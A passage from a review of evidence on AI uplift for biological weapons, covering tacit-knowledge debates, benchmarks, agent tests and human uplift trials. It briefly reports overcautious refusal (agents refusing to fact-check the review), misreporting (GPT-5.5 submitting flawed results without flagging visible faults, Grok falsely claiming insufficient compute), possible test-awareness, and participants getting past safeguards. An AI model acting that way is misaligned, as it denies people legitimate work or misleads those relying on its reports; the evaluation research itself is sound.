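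Jia and colleagues show how common the basic skills are by noting that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. About 7,500 students, some still at school, compete each year in iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology. Amateurs also work in community laboratories and at home.

These figures are good evidence that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. But most of the people counted had teachers, proper equipment and permission to be there, so the amateurs are a better comparison for somebody working alone. The essay also relies on the claim that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. Outsiders can't easily check this, because publishing detailed evidence for it would help attackers. Even if the essay is right, it is about producing a pathogen, and the later stages of making a weapon could still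 be difficult.

Seth Donoughe, who until recently led SecureBio's work on AI, writes in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that close study has generally found that scientists overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree with each other, and how hard it is to write down their knowledge for others. He gives no figures, and says it is an open empirical question how much expertise is truly impossible to write down. But if he is right, retired weapons scientists are likely to exaggerate in interviews the importance of what only they knew.

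Revill and Jefferson take a position between the two camps. They argue that information technology in general has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. A video, for instance, can show a movement that a written description leaves vague. AI could further reduce the need for tacit knowledge without ever eliminating it.

### Can a beginner spot bad advice?

Beginners don't always have to recognise bad AI advice before they act on it, though they may well miss errors, as Ouagrham-Gormley warns. Breivik ran into unexpected problems and worked through them. On Jia and colleagues' timescale, a beginner could learn to recognise common failures within months. Failures are harder to deal with when the beginner can't tell whether the advice, the materials or their own technique was to blame, and a chatbot that has only the beginner's description may not be able to identify the cause either.

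*LLM novice uplift on dual-use, in silico biology tasks* (2026) provides some evidence from computer-based tasks. Beginners did much better with language models than without them, but the models often did even better alone, so the beginners weren't getting the best out of them. Models will probably make fewer mistakes over time, which would weaken this part of Ouagrham-Gormley's argument but not her other objection, that even perfect instructions don't give people the skill to carry them out.

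### From a bomb to a biological weapon

Brent and McKelvey's comparison with Breivik is about the work's complexity, while Ouagrham-Gormley is more worried about its unpredictability. A procedure with many steps may be manageable if each step gives the same result every time. But living things vary, and they respond to conditions that their handlers may not be able to measure. Olvera adds that a trace of contamination often makes no difference in chemistry, whereas in biology an unwanted organism can multiply.

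Aum Shinrikyo offers a rough comparison because it tried both biological and chemical weapons, with the same money and management. Its biological attacks failed, but in 1995 it killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon. One group isn't enough to show that biological weapons are harder, and the cult may have had better chemists than biologists. Even so, its record is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from Breivik.

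The commenter who criticised Olvera's account of Aum, and who said they had worked with DNA, also thought the essay exaggerated how delicate ordinary laboratory work is. They argued that basic coordination and some familiarity with the equipment are enough for most tasks. This fits the lower end of Jia and colleagues' ranking. Whether it holds for a whole project depends on how many of the steps are ordinary laboratory work.

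### From a state to a small group

A small group could skip some of the work a Soviet factory had to do, and might accept a poor result. Two or three people also have fewer communication problems than a large, secretive organisation.

However, the Soviet factory had advantages that no small group could match, such as being able to call in the weapon's designers. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a group's prior expertise makes a large difference. A former weapons scientist returning to the work after thirty years would have an easier time than a civilian biologist, who would be well ahead of someone with no training.

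The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* similarly argues that the usefulness of AI depends partly on a group's "absorptive capacity", its ability to take in and use new knowledge. It is therefore difficult to infer a single level of risk from the historical cases. The same model could be nearly useless to a cult with no biologists but quite valuable to a trained biologist who lacked one skill.

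### What would settle the question

The two sides predict different results for an experiment in which beginners attempt a long but harmless laboratory project. One group would have only written instructions and the internet, another would also have an AI system, and a third would have an experienced scientist working beside them. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, the group with the scientist should do far better than the other two, and newer models should do little to narrow the gap. If Brent and McKelvey are right, people with a good AI system should do almost as well as those with the scientist.

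Researchers have tried part of this comparison. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that AI models from mid-2025 gave beginners no statistically significant advantage in completing a set of laboratory tasks, though there were signs of modest help with some. Adding a group that worked beside an experienced scientist would show how much the scientist's help improves results, and so how much help AI would need to replace.

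Even that experiment would mostly test personal knowledge. To study the communal and organisational kinds, researchers would need a harmless version of what happened at Stepnogorsk, in which one team develops a process and another has to make it work somewhere else. Some of the receiving teams would get the documents, some the documents and an AI system, and some a visit from the people who wrote the documents. If the teams with AI succeeded about as often and as quickly as those with visitors, it would be hard to keep treating the Soviet experience as a guide to what AI can't do. If they got stuck where the teams with only documents did, the results would support Ouagrham-Gormley's case much more strongly than interviews about the Cold War can.

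Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI, to make expertise easier to transfer eventually. For now, she writes, experts have to calibrate such systems for each new kind of work. A useful test would therefore also record how often an experienced person had to step in, to show how much the robot still depends on experts.

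## Tests of AI models on their own

The historical cases can't show what a language model would contribute, so researchers test the models themselves. The simplest method is to give a model a set of problems and mark its answers. This requires no human participants or laboratory, so evaluators can repeat it with every new release. Epoch AI looked at eight AI companies and found that the biological evaluations the companies reported most often were tests of this kind with publicly described methods.

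### How a question benchmark works

The Virology Capabilities Test is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for an AI model called Beam, the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A model can therefore score highly without planning or carrying out anything harmful, though a high score is still evidence of practical knowledge that could be relevant to misuse. The related Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the same kinds of skill but concentrates on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected as potential weapons.

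Question format greatly affects scores. On a multiple-choice question with four options, someone who knows nothing will be right a quarter of the time. Test writers can make guessing much harder by listing several statements, asking which are true, and giving credit only for a completely correct set. A person who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a set of five completely right only about 33% of the time. So the virologists' low average on the Virology Capabilities Test doesn't mean they misjudge most of the problems in their own laboratories.

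Open-ended questions are closer to how people use chatbots, but someone has to judge the answers. Experts are slow and expensive, so some evaluators use another language model instead. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tried this at RAND and concluded that they needed a more rigorous study of the grader's accuracy. One difficulty was writing marking instructions that handled the order of steps properly. Automated graders can also penalise the wrong thing. When Lee and colleagues had three language models review how AI agents had approached a task, Grok got low marks on many points because it showed little of its reasoning.

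An expert baseline is the score that human specialists get on the same questions, so it depends on who counts as a specialist. The virologists, who could use the internet and answered questions from their own fields, should have been hard to beat. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recruited people with PhDs in biology or chemistry, or equivalent experience, which could include four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that policy background may know much less about laboratory technique than a working virologist. The institute also gives two figures for its biology baseline, 38% on a chart and 40–50% in the text. The difference hardly matters now that the best models score far above both, but it could affect the date on which a model is said to have first overtaken the experts.

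Chance also affects scores, especially on a short test. Beam's results cover only the 107 text-only questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, leaving out the 172 that need images. If a model gets 60% of the 107 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 69%, treating the questions as a random sample of those the virologists might have written. Two leading models a few points apart could easily swap places on a different 107 questions. But experts averaged only 21.1% on the text-only questions, so a model at 60% would still be clearly ahead of them.

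### After models overtake the experts

OpenAI's o3 outscored nearly all the virologists in 2025. In April 2026, SecureBio tested an unreleased model that exceeded all the expert scores on the organisation's knowledge tests. Comparing leading models with experts is therefore no longer very useful for telling new models apart. But GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% on the virology test leaves room for improvement, so that test can still show whether one model is better than another.

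If a model couldn't answer questions about troubleshooting, it was unlikely to be much help to somebody with a failed experiment, so a developer who saw low scores could reasonably stop testing there. High scores are harder to interpret, because a beginner may not be able to act on good advice. As scores have risen, developers can no longer rule out a risk so easily, and they need other evidence to tell how large it is.

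In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked what benchmark data can still show about changes in AI capabilities. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. In its simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), where a is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, so the chance is 50% when the two are equal.

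Suppose one model has an ability of 2 and a newer one has an ability of 3. On an easy question, with a difficulty of 0, they would be right 88% and 95% of the time, so it would take many such questions to tell them apart. On a question with a difficulty of 2.5, they would be right 38% and 62% of the time. The harder question separates these two models much better, but it would be nearly useless for comparing two weak models that almost always got it wrong.

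Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but a harder group still distinguishes between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks, which is more worrying than a few more points on easy questions would be. However, the statistics can only show that a task is hard for models. Evidence about people is needed to tell whether the same task is what stops them from making a weapon.

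Evaluators also have to decide whether to publish their questions. Published questions can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then score well partly from memory. UK AISI keeps its question sets private, and Lee and colleagues withheld theirs to keep the test valid for future use. But outsiders then can't check how good the questions are. Epoch AI found that very little is known about the quality of the companies' biological evaluations, apart from the public benchmarks.

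### Scores and refusals

A model can fail a question because it doesn't know the answer or because it declines to give one. Removing the safeguards would leave only the first kind of failure. SecureBio ran its April 2026 test and its later test of GPT-6.2 Astra with the developer's biological filters switched off. Lee and colleagues left safeguards on and counted refusals as failures. Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower than other models on some questions partly because it declined to answer, so a low total in their test doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacked the knowledge.

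Refusals also affect people with legitimate purposes. Turner's 2026 review is largely about how far these measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner tried to use a group of AI agents to check the review's facts and statistics, but nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, so Turner checked them by hand.

### Which stages the questions cover

The questions mostly concern the knowledge behind laboratory work, such as designing an experiment, choosing a technique and working out why something failed. Of the stages Ouagrham-Gormley lists, this knowledge is most relevant to production and much less relevant to scale-up, stabilisation or dissemination. A written test also can't measure whether people could obtain materials, work together or keep a project secret.

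Written questions leave out some of the work even within the stages they cover. Whoever writes a troubleshooting question has already decided which details matter and included them. A beginner with a failed experiment has to choose the details alone, and may leave out the one that explains the failure. A model could therefore answer the question very well and still give the beginner poor advice.

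### Tests in which agents act

In an agent test, the model gets a goal and some software, such as a web browser and a way to run code, and has to produce a result. This tests whether the model can apply what it knows. SecureBio's ABC-Bench covers three technical steps related to assembling DNA, and one of its tasks is writing code to operate laboratory robots. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares the agents with PhD biologists who had at least a year's experience of molecular biology and two years of coding.

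Every agent outperformed the median expert, according to the summary of *ABC-Bench*. The agents consistently matched or beat the biologists on tasks based on well-documented procedures, but had more mixed results on tasks that needed biological creativity. The tasks require software skills as well as biology, and language models are very good at writing code, so some of the agents' lead may have come from coding skill. That would make the comparison less informative about how they would do against a biologist in lab work.

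Brady, Lee and colleagues at RAND studied the step from a design on a computer to physical DNA. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as Turner explains in *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026). The models, acting as agents, had to prepare DNA designs for a laboratory instrument, operate it through a simulated interface, and write instructions for the laboratory work. One task was harmless and another involved part of a virus. The researchers judged the designs against criteria that included expert review.

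Models released before GPT-5, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, kept making the same small mistake, which would have made their designs fail in the laboratory. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably met all the criteria. Because one small mistake made so much difference, an assessor who saw only the older models' failures could have badly underestimated how soon newer models would succeed.

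The older models also had some success. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026), the RAND report on the study, all eight models produced biologically coherent designs in some attempts, and one of o3's harmless designs worked in a laboratory after minor changes to its instructions. Four of the models refused every request involving the virus, so the study couldn't measure how well they would have done. The researchers warned against treating these refusals as effective protection, because they had not seriously tried to get past them.

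Lee and colleagues concentrated on biological tools. They tested seven models released between February and April 2026, including three with open weights, which anyone can download and run. First, agents with web access had to name a suitable tool for a given job. The researchers wrote 61 questions and asked each in two forms, one with 53 options to choose from and one with none. Each model answered both forms of every question three times, and biologists on the team reviewed the literature to decide which answers to accept.

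The agents were good at matching a tool to a function, and six of the seven scored above 80% on the multiple-choice version. When the questions described a fuller biological goal, scores fell to roughly 30–70%. Refusals account for part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The researchers wrote the two sets of questions separately, so the second set may have been harder, and the drop doesn't show that the agents understood the tools but not the biology.

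The agents then had to operate two tools. On one task, an attempt succeeded only if the agent submitted a number within 0.01 of the right answer. On the other, software ran six checks. Three tested whether the agent had used the tool's main functions and produced a valid file, and three tested whether the output met basic biological requirements. Each agent attempted every version of each task ten times.

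Most of the agents that attempted the tasks could complete them, but few did so every time. Many failures came from a single mistake in an otherwise sensible approach. The researchers thought a user who checked the work and asked questions might prevent many of these failures, even without knowing the tool. For example, Grok often abandoned one task because it wrongly assumed the computer wasn't powerful enough, which a user could probably have corrected with a short reply.

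The researchers also varied how much biological information they gave the agents, to represent users with different levels of knowledge. More information didn't reliably help, and on one task the agents did worse with it. This is only weak evidence that experts would get no more out of an agent than novices, because much of the extra information had little to do with the agents' mistakes. A real expert could notice those mistakes and respond to them.

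In 2024, by comparison, OpenAI found that a specially trained version of GPT-4o succeeded 10% of the time on a task using AlphaFold, and that o1 never succeeded. The tasks differed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but operating a biological tool no longer looks like a reliable obstacle for a language model.

Lee and colleagues caution that their study may underestimate what a person and an agent could do together, because the agents worked from a single set of instructions with no human help. On the other hand, the researchers had already downloaded the tools and installed most of what they needed, and nobody tested whether the resulting designs would work. The agents may also have realised they were being tested and behaved differently, though the researchers couldn't tell in which direction. The study can't show uplift because no humans did the same tasks, and a biologist with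 the tool's manual might have done better or worse than the agents.

### Why biological tools need their own tests

An agent's ability to operate a tool doesn't show how dangerous the tool is. Tools that work on genetic sequences or protein structures can't answer written questions. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that methods designed for language models won't work on such tools, and that evaluators should give them computational tasks instead. Evaluators tested Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, with an existing benchmark for protein design and prediction.

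Most early assessments didn't cover these tools. Pannu and colleagues knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessment of any AI model trained on biological sequences or structures. The US National Academies noted in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that most risk assessments had focused on general chatbots. They added that designing a biological agent that can spread is more complicated than designing a toxic molecule. A tool's success with molecules is therefore a poor guide to what AI can do with living pathogens.

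There are too many tools to test them all thoroughly. Lee and colleagues cite an index by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe that identified more than 1,100 tools released since 2019. The index rates each tool's maturity, availability and potential for misuse. Lee and colleagues left out the many tools that only display or analyse existing biological data, because these don't materially help anyone design something new. Tools that make predictions or generate designs are the greater concern.

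Pannu and colleagues recommend assessing what a tool can do in general instead of checking its performance on a list of known pathogens. A list is clear and easy for developers to follow, but it can miss new dangers and make people feel safer than they are. They would prioritize abilities that could contribute to a pandemic, because a pathogen that spreads between people can cause harm far beyond the original attack. When they wrote, only one of the AI abilities they listed as examples had been fully achieved and scientifically validated.

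They also want developers to decide before testing which results would be unacceptable and what they would do about them. Otherwise a company could see a worrying score and then find reasons to dismiss it. Setting such a threshold is difficult for a design tool because its output is only a prediction. Someone has to make and test a design to find out whether it works, and if the design is dangerous, that could cause the accident the assessment is meant to prevent. The US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations for this reason.

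The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that evaluators should test language models and tools together, because the combination may have abilities that neither shows alone. A language model agent can supply the skill needed to run a tool, and the tool can make predictions that the language model can't.

When an agent and a tool fail a test together, however, it can be hard to tell which caused the failure. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring how the agents used the tools, not whether the designs were good. That was sensible for a first study of agents, but it leaves the forum's main question unanswered. An evaluator would need to test the agent alone, the tool alone and the two together to learn how much each contributes.

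Agents could also change who has access to a tool. Some developers release only partial information about a tool, to protect its commercial value or to limit misuse. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), UK AISI describes a benchmark, built with SecureBio, that tests whether agents can re-create published tools from limited information. If they can, keeping the original private offers less protection. An assessment of the tool would then have to consider the available agents as well as the developer's access rules.

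### From passed subtasks to the whole process

A model's scores on parts of a project can overstate its ability to complete the whole. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models outperforming PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. But EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) recounts that the models still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in routine laboratory work, from start to finish. The institute reported this in December 2025, and newer models may no longer have this difficulty.

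One reason is that tests of separate steps usually start from correct inputs, while each step in a real project starts from whatever the previous one produced, including its mistakes. Lee and colleagues saw GPT-5.5 submit several results without mentioning a fault that was visible in its own output. In a test, this counts as a failed attempt and the next attempt starts afresh. In a longer project, the agent might carry on with the faulty result, and the fault might go unnoticed until an experiment failed weeks later.

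Small failure rates also compound over many steps. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, it has only about a 35% chance of completing all ten. With three independent tries at the whole sequence, its chance of succeeding at least once rises to about 72%. Repeating a computer task may take minutes, so an unreliable agent could still be useful there if someone can tell which attempt worked. In a laboratory, each attempt uses time and materials, and the cause of a failure may be unclear.

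The choice of steps also matters. SecureBio chose the three in ABC-Bench because they were technically demanding and measurable. But the hardest parts of a project, such as deciding what to do after an ambiguous result, may be difficult to measure. A model could therefore pass every available test and still be bad at the parts nobody has found a way to test.

A failed subtask is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a model that can't complete a project alone might still do the rest if a person did the step it failed. In the RAND study of DNA design, one small correction would have fixed the older models' recurring mistake. Assessors therefore need to know whether the people in their threat model could make up for the AI's weaknesses, which they can't learn by testing the AI alone.

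Lee and colleagues suggest that future tests cover longer parts of a biological workflow, compare agents with both experts and non-experts, and check some results in a laboratory using safe substitutes. A longer test on a computer would show how well an agent handles its own earlier mistakes. But even a perfect run would produce only a design and a set of instructions, and the staff at Stepnogorsk started with more than that and still worked for five years.

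## Studies of people planning and answering questions with AI

Unlike tests of models alone, uplift trials include human participants. In most of these trials, participants write plans or answer questions at a desk.

### The first studies

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which students used chatbots as part of a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people had an hour and then reported what they had found. The exercise had no comparison group, and its results were the groups' own reports, with no scores. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so some of what they learned may not have come from the chatbots. Soice and colleagues called it a qualitative exercise rather than a rigorous experiment.

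In the RAND report *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) added the missing comparison with teams that had only the internet. They put 36 researchers into 12 teams of three, and each team played a malicious group planning an attack in one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. Each team member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks.

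Eight experts rated the plans from 1 to 9, four of them judging the biology and four the operational side. Mouton and colleagues combined the two ratings using the geometric mean (the square root of their product). This penalises a plan that is weak on one side, which is reasonable for a process in which one bad part can ruin the rest. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, giving it a combined score of 2.37, compared with 2.88 under an ordinary average.

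The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. But with only 12 teams, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to about 0.8 points better. None of the plans, with or without AI, was good enough to guide an effective attack.

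Some summaries count 15 teams because Mouton and colleagues added three outside the main comparison. Judging by these three, who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. Two of them had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. Their plans ranked last and third from last, even though both teams had access to a model. The third team was highly experienced with language models and got the best score, 5.24. However, only four experts rated its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by its chat logs, the team's success on the biology also came from careful reading of scientific papers, not from the model.

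OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of individuals instead of teams. The company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Each participant did five tasks, one for each stage from ideation to release, and typically finished in about three hours.

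GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which is used because researchers who make many comparisons are likely to find a few "significant" differences by luck. The correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so with ten comparisons, each has to meet a threshold of 0.5%. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that a test of total accuracy alone would have needed no correction and would have given a significant result.

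Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to the correction. It would make sense for a company trying to prove that its drug works, where the main danger is a false positive. But OpenAI itself pointed out that missing a real effect may be the worse mistake in a safety test. Walsh also thought that OpenAI and RAND might both have overstated their conclusions. RAND had announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, although its researchers had studied only the quality of plans.

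### Refusals and skill with AI

One of the two models in the RAND study refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet. For that model, Mouton and colleagues were therefore largely comparing two groups that both relied on the internet. The second model answered more freely, but its users lost time checking its answers and dealing with its safeguards.

OpenAI gave its experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The results don't show whether the experts gained more because they knew more biology or because their model refused less often.

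Anthropic now generally removes safeguards for its trials with human participants, because results from a trial with safeguards on would become misleading as soon as somebody found a way around them.

Participants also differ in how well they use AI. OpenAI taught its participants how to question a model and what mistakes to expect. About half of the students already used language models every day, but very few of the experts did. Participants with more experience weren't noticeably more accurate, though there were too few participants to tell whether experience helps. By 2026 Anthropic was pairing biologists with specialists in using language models, to reduce the risk of underestimating a model because a biologist questioned it poorly.

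### Fifty-seven novices

The strongest evidence that AI helps beginners with desk-based biology comes from *LLM novice uplift on dual-use, in silico biology tasks*, a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. It covered eight sets of tasks and 57 novices. Ten of them, from backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, with AI on one task and without it on the next, so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without AI. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program. Most did a single long task, either with or without AI.

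Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could use several leading models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and check one model's answers against another's. The RAND and OpenAI studies had given each participant only one model.

The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which divides one group's odds of being right by the other's, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high, so novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups, and even the low end of the interval is far above that, so chance is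 an unlikely explanation for the result.

*LLM novice uplift on dual-use, in silico biology tasks* compared novices, with and without AI, to experts who worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored about 22%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while experts scored 31%. On a test of molecular biology, experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. A novice with AI can therefore beat an unaided expert on some questions of this kind, but the study does not show how well an expert with AI would do.

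The models alone often did better than novices using them. The best model scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, nearly twice the score of the novices who had AI. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. Deferring makes sense on a test where the models outperform the people, but somebody who does it can't catch the models' mistakes.

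On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The researchers suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. But a few participants found questions from this exam posted online, which may have inflated the novices' score.

Only one of the eight task sets showed no gain. On a long virology design task, novices averaged 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, which the researchers treat as statistically similar. They had given every participant the most important scientific paper for the task, and they suspect that participants therefore mainly had to read rather than search for information. If so, much of the benefit of AI may come from finding the right source. However, their analysis of the participants' written responses suggests a different explanation,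 because AI users corrected major errors more often but did no more independent research. The virology results aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

Novices in both groups were overconfident. When participants with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without it. Overconfidence matters more in a long project than on a test, because people rarely check answers they feel certain about.

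About 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The researchers conclude that safeguards at the time did very little to prevent misuse. But some participants had experience testing language models, so an ordinary beginner might have struggled more. The sample is also smaller than it appears, because ten people provided the answers for six of the eight task sets.

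### When one mistake is enough

Anthropic's more recent trials count the mistakes that would ruin a whole procedure, which an average score can hide.

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. The comparison did not count OpenAI's 2024 study. Anthropic had given groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. One group had only the internet, which Anthropic chose as the baseline because it is the most accessible alternative to AI.

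By 2026 the participants were experts and the grading was stricter. In April Anthropic published the system card, or test report, for its new model Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for producing a hard-to-make virus. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview attempt the task five times on its own, as an agent. Summaries that mention 33 participants include these five attempts with the 28 people.

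Graders marked each procedure out of 96 and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. People using Mythos Preview wrote significantly better procedures than people with only the internet, but their procedures still averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the best procedure had two. The agent, working without human help, averaged 4.0, and none of its procedures would have worked as written. Its procedures earned 68% of the available marks on average, according to an outside summary of the system card's *Section 2*.

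Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the average had been below 1.8 critical failures. If each of the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent of the others, fewer than 1% of procedures would have no critical failures at an average of 4.3, compared with about 15% at an average of 1.8. These percentages are only illustrative, because somebody who misunderstands one step will often get related steps wrong too. But a fairly modest improvement in the average could produce a large increase in the number of workable procedures.

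The trials are too small to rank models that perform similarly. People with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while people with Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial averaged 5.6. Opus 4.6 may have been less useful for this task, or the difference could be due to chance, since each group had only ten people. It could also be due to the schedule, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

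In a separate trial, Anthropic asked ten biologists with similar training to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack. Outside experts judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes developed participants' unworkable ideas in detail without questioning them. Anthropic got a similar result with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, using five teams that each included a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. All five plans had critical gaps. The system card mentions no comparison group for either trial, so the results don't show how much the model contributed to the quality of the plans.

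### Time and grading

A short trial could underestimate uplift. The participants in OpenAI's study spent only 20 to 30 minutes on each task, much less than somebody planning an attack would spend. In *LLM novice uplift on dual-use, in silico biology tasks*, people with AI kept improving on most task sets as they spent longer, while people without it hardly improved. But the RAND teams had up to 80 hours per person and showed no clear benefit, so extra time may not help much if the model is weak or keeps refusing.

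Giving people and models equal resources is even harder. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines a task in which both designed biological sequences. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing and a limit on how much text it could process. The reviewers estimate that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, which would make the model look worse than it is.

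Marking schemes differ as well. In the OpenAI study, a participant who missed an early step got no accuracy marks for the later ones. This reflects how a real procedure can fail, but, as Walsh points out, it gives nearly the same score to somebody who made one early mistake and somebody who knew nothing. The scores then can't show which step people found hardest, although that would help decide where to put safeguards.

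Graders may also reward people for writing more. OpenAI found that participants with GPT-4 tended to give longer answers with more of the relevant details. Participants who searched the internet without GPT-4 may have found the same details without writing them down. Part of the apparent improvement in completeness could therefore come from participants with GPT-4 recording more of what they found.

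Whether participants grade their own work also matters. Experts who developed attack scenarios with Anthropic's Mythos 5 rated them as largely feasible. In the assessment of Mythos Preview, outside experts graded the biologists' plans and found technical gaps in even the best ones. The Mythos 5 group had more relevant expertise and may have produced better plans, but people also tend to overlook weaknesses in their own ideas.

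### Novices or experts?

Whether AI helps novices or experts more depends partly on how improvement is measured. Suppose a novice's plan would contain ten critical mistakes without AI and four with it, while an expert's would contain two without AI and none with it. AI removes more mistakes from the novice's plan, but only the expert's plan might work. Novices would therefore seem the main concern if a study reported average improvement, but experts would if it counted workable plans.

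OpenAI's study included both students and experts, but gave the two groups different versions of the model. OpenAI warned against comparing the groups, partly because the students were older and more experienced than intended. The SecureBio and Scale AI study gave AI only to novices, and Anthropic's virus trial included only people with PhD-level training. The results of the last two studies can't be compared directly because they used different tasks and models.

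Anthropic has come closer to a direct comparison in exercises about defence. For Mythos 5, it paired each of six biologists with someone skilled in using language models and asked each pair to design a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

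Six teams is a small sample for that conclusion. If specialists and non-specialists were equally good, non-specialists would take the top two places 20% of the time by chance. The result is better evidence against a large specialist advantage than evidence that the advantage has disappeared. In September 2026, Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, and the specialists did slightly better. The graders couldn't reliably tell which teams were specialists. Neither exercise included teams without AI, so the task itself may explain part of the similarity between the groups.

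The specialists' remaining advantage seemed to be noticing details the model had missed. Anthropic observed more generally that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations were more likely to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward. Anthropic also asked a group of its science fellows to plan an attack with Mythos 5.1. The model contributed a lot to the design, but the plans were only marginally feasible, and the fellows said they needed their own knowledge to ask useful questions.

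Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most in the areas where they knew least. One cautioned that this might be an illusion, since people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field. This is a problem for any study that asks users how much AI helped them, because a beginner may report a great deal of help from advice that an expert would recognise as wrong.

A better test would give novices and experts the same task, with half of each group using the same AI model and the other half using only the internet. Graders who didn't know which group had produced each plan would count the critical mistakes. Even this test would show only who writes better plans, and there seems to be no public laboratory trial of how much AI helps experts.

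### From a plan to the work it describes

A written plan can cover more of the development process than almost any other kind of evidence. A grader can check whether the author has considered every stage and put the steps in a sensible order, and whether the resources assumed at one stage are available at another. The RAND teams, for example, had to make the biological and operational parts of their plans fit the same scenario.

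OpenAI, by contrast, based its five tasks on different biological agents so that nobody could combine the answers into instructions for a weapon. This was responsible, but it meant that a participant could do well on all five tasks without planning a single project from beginning to end.

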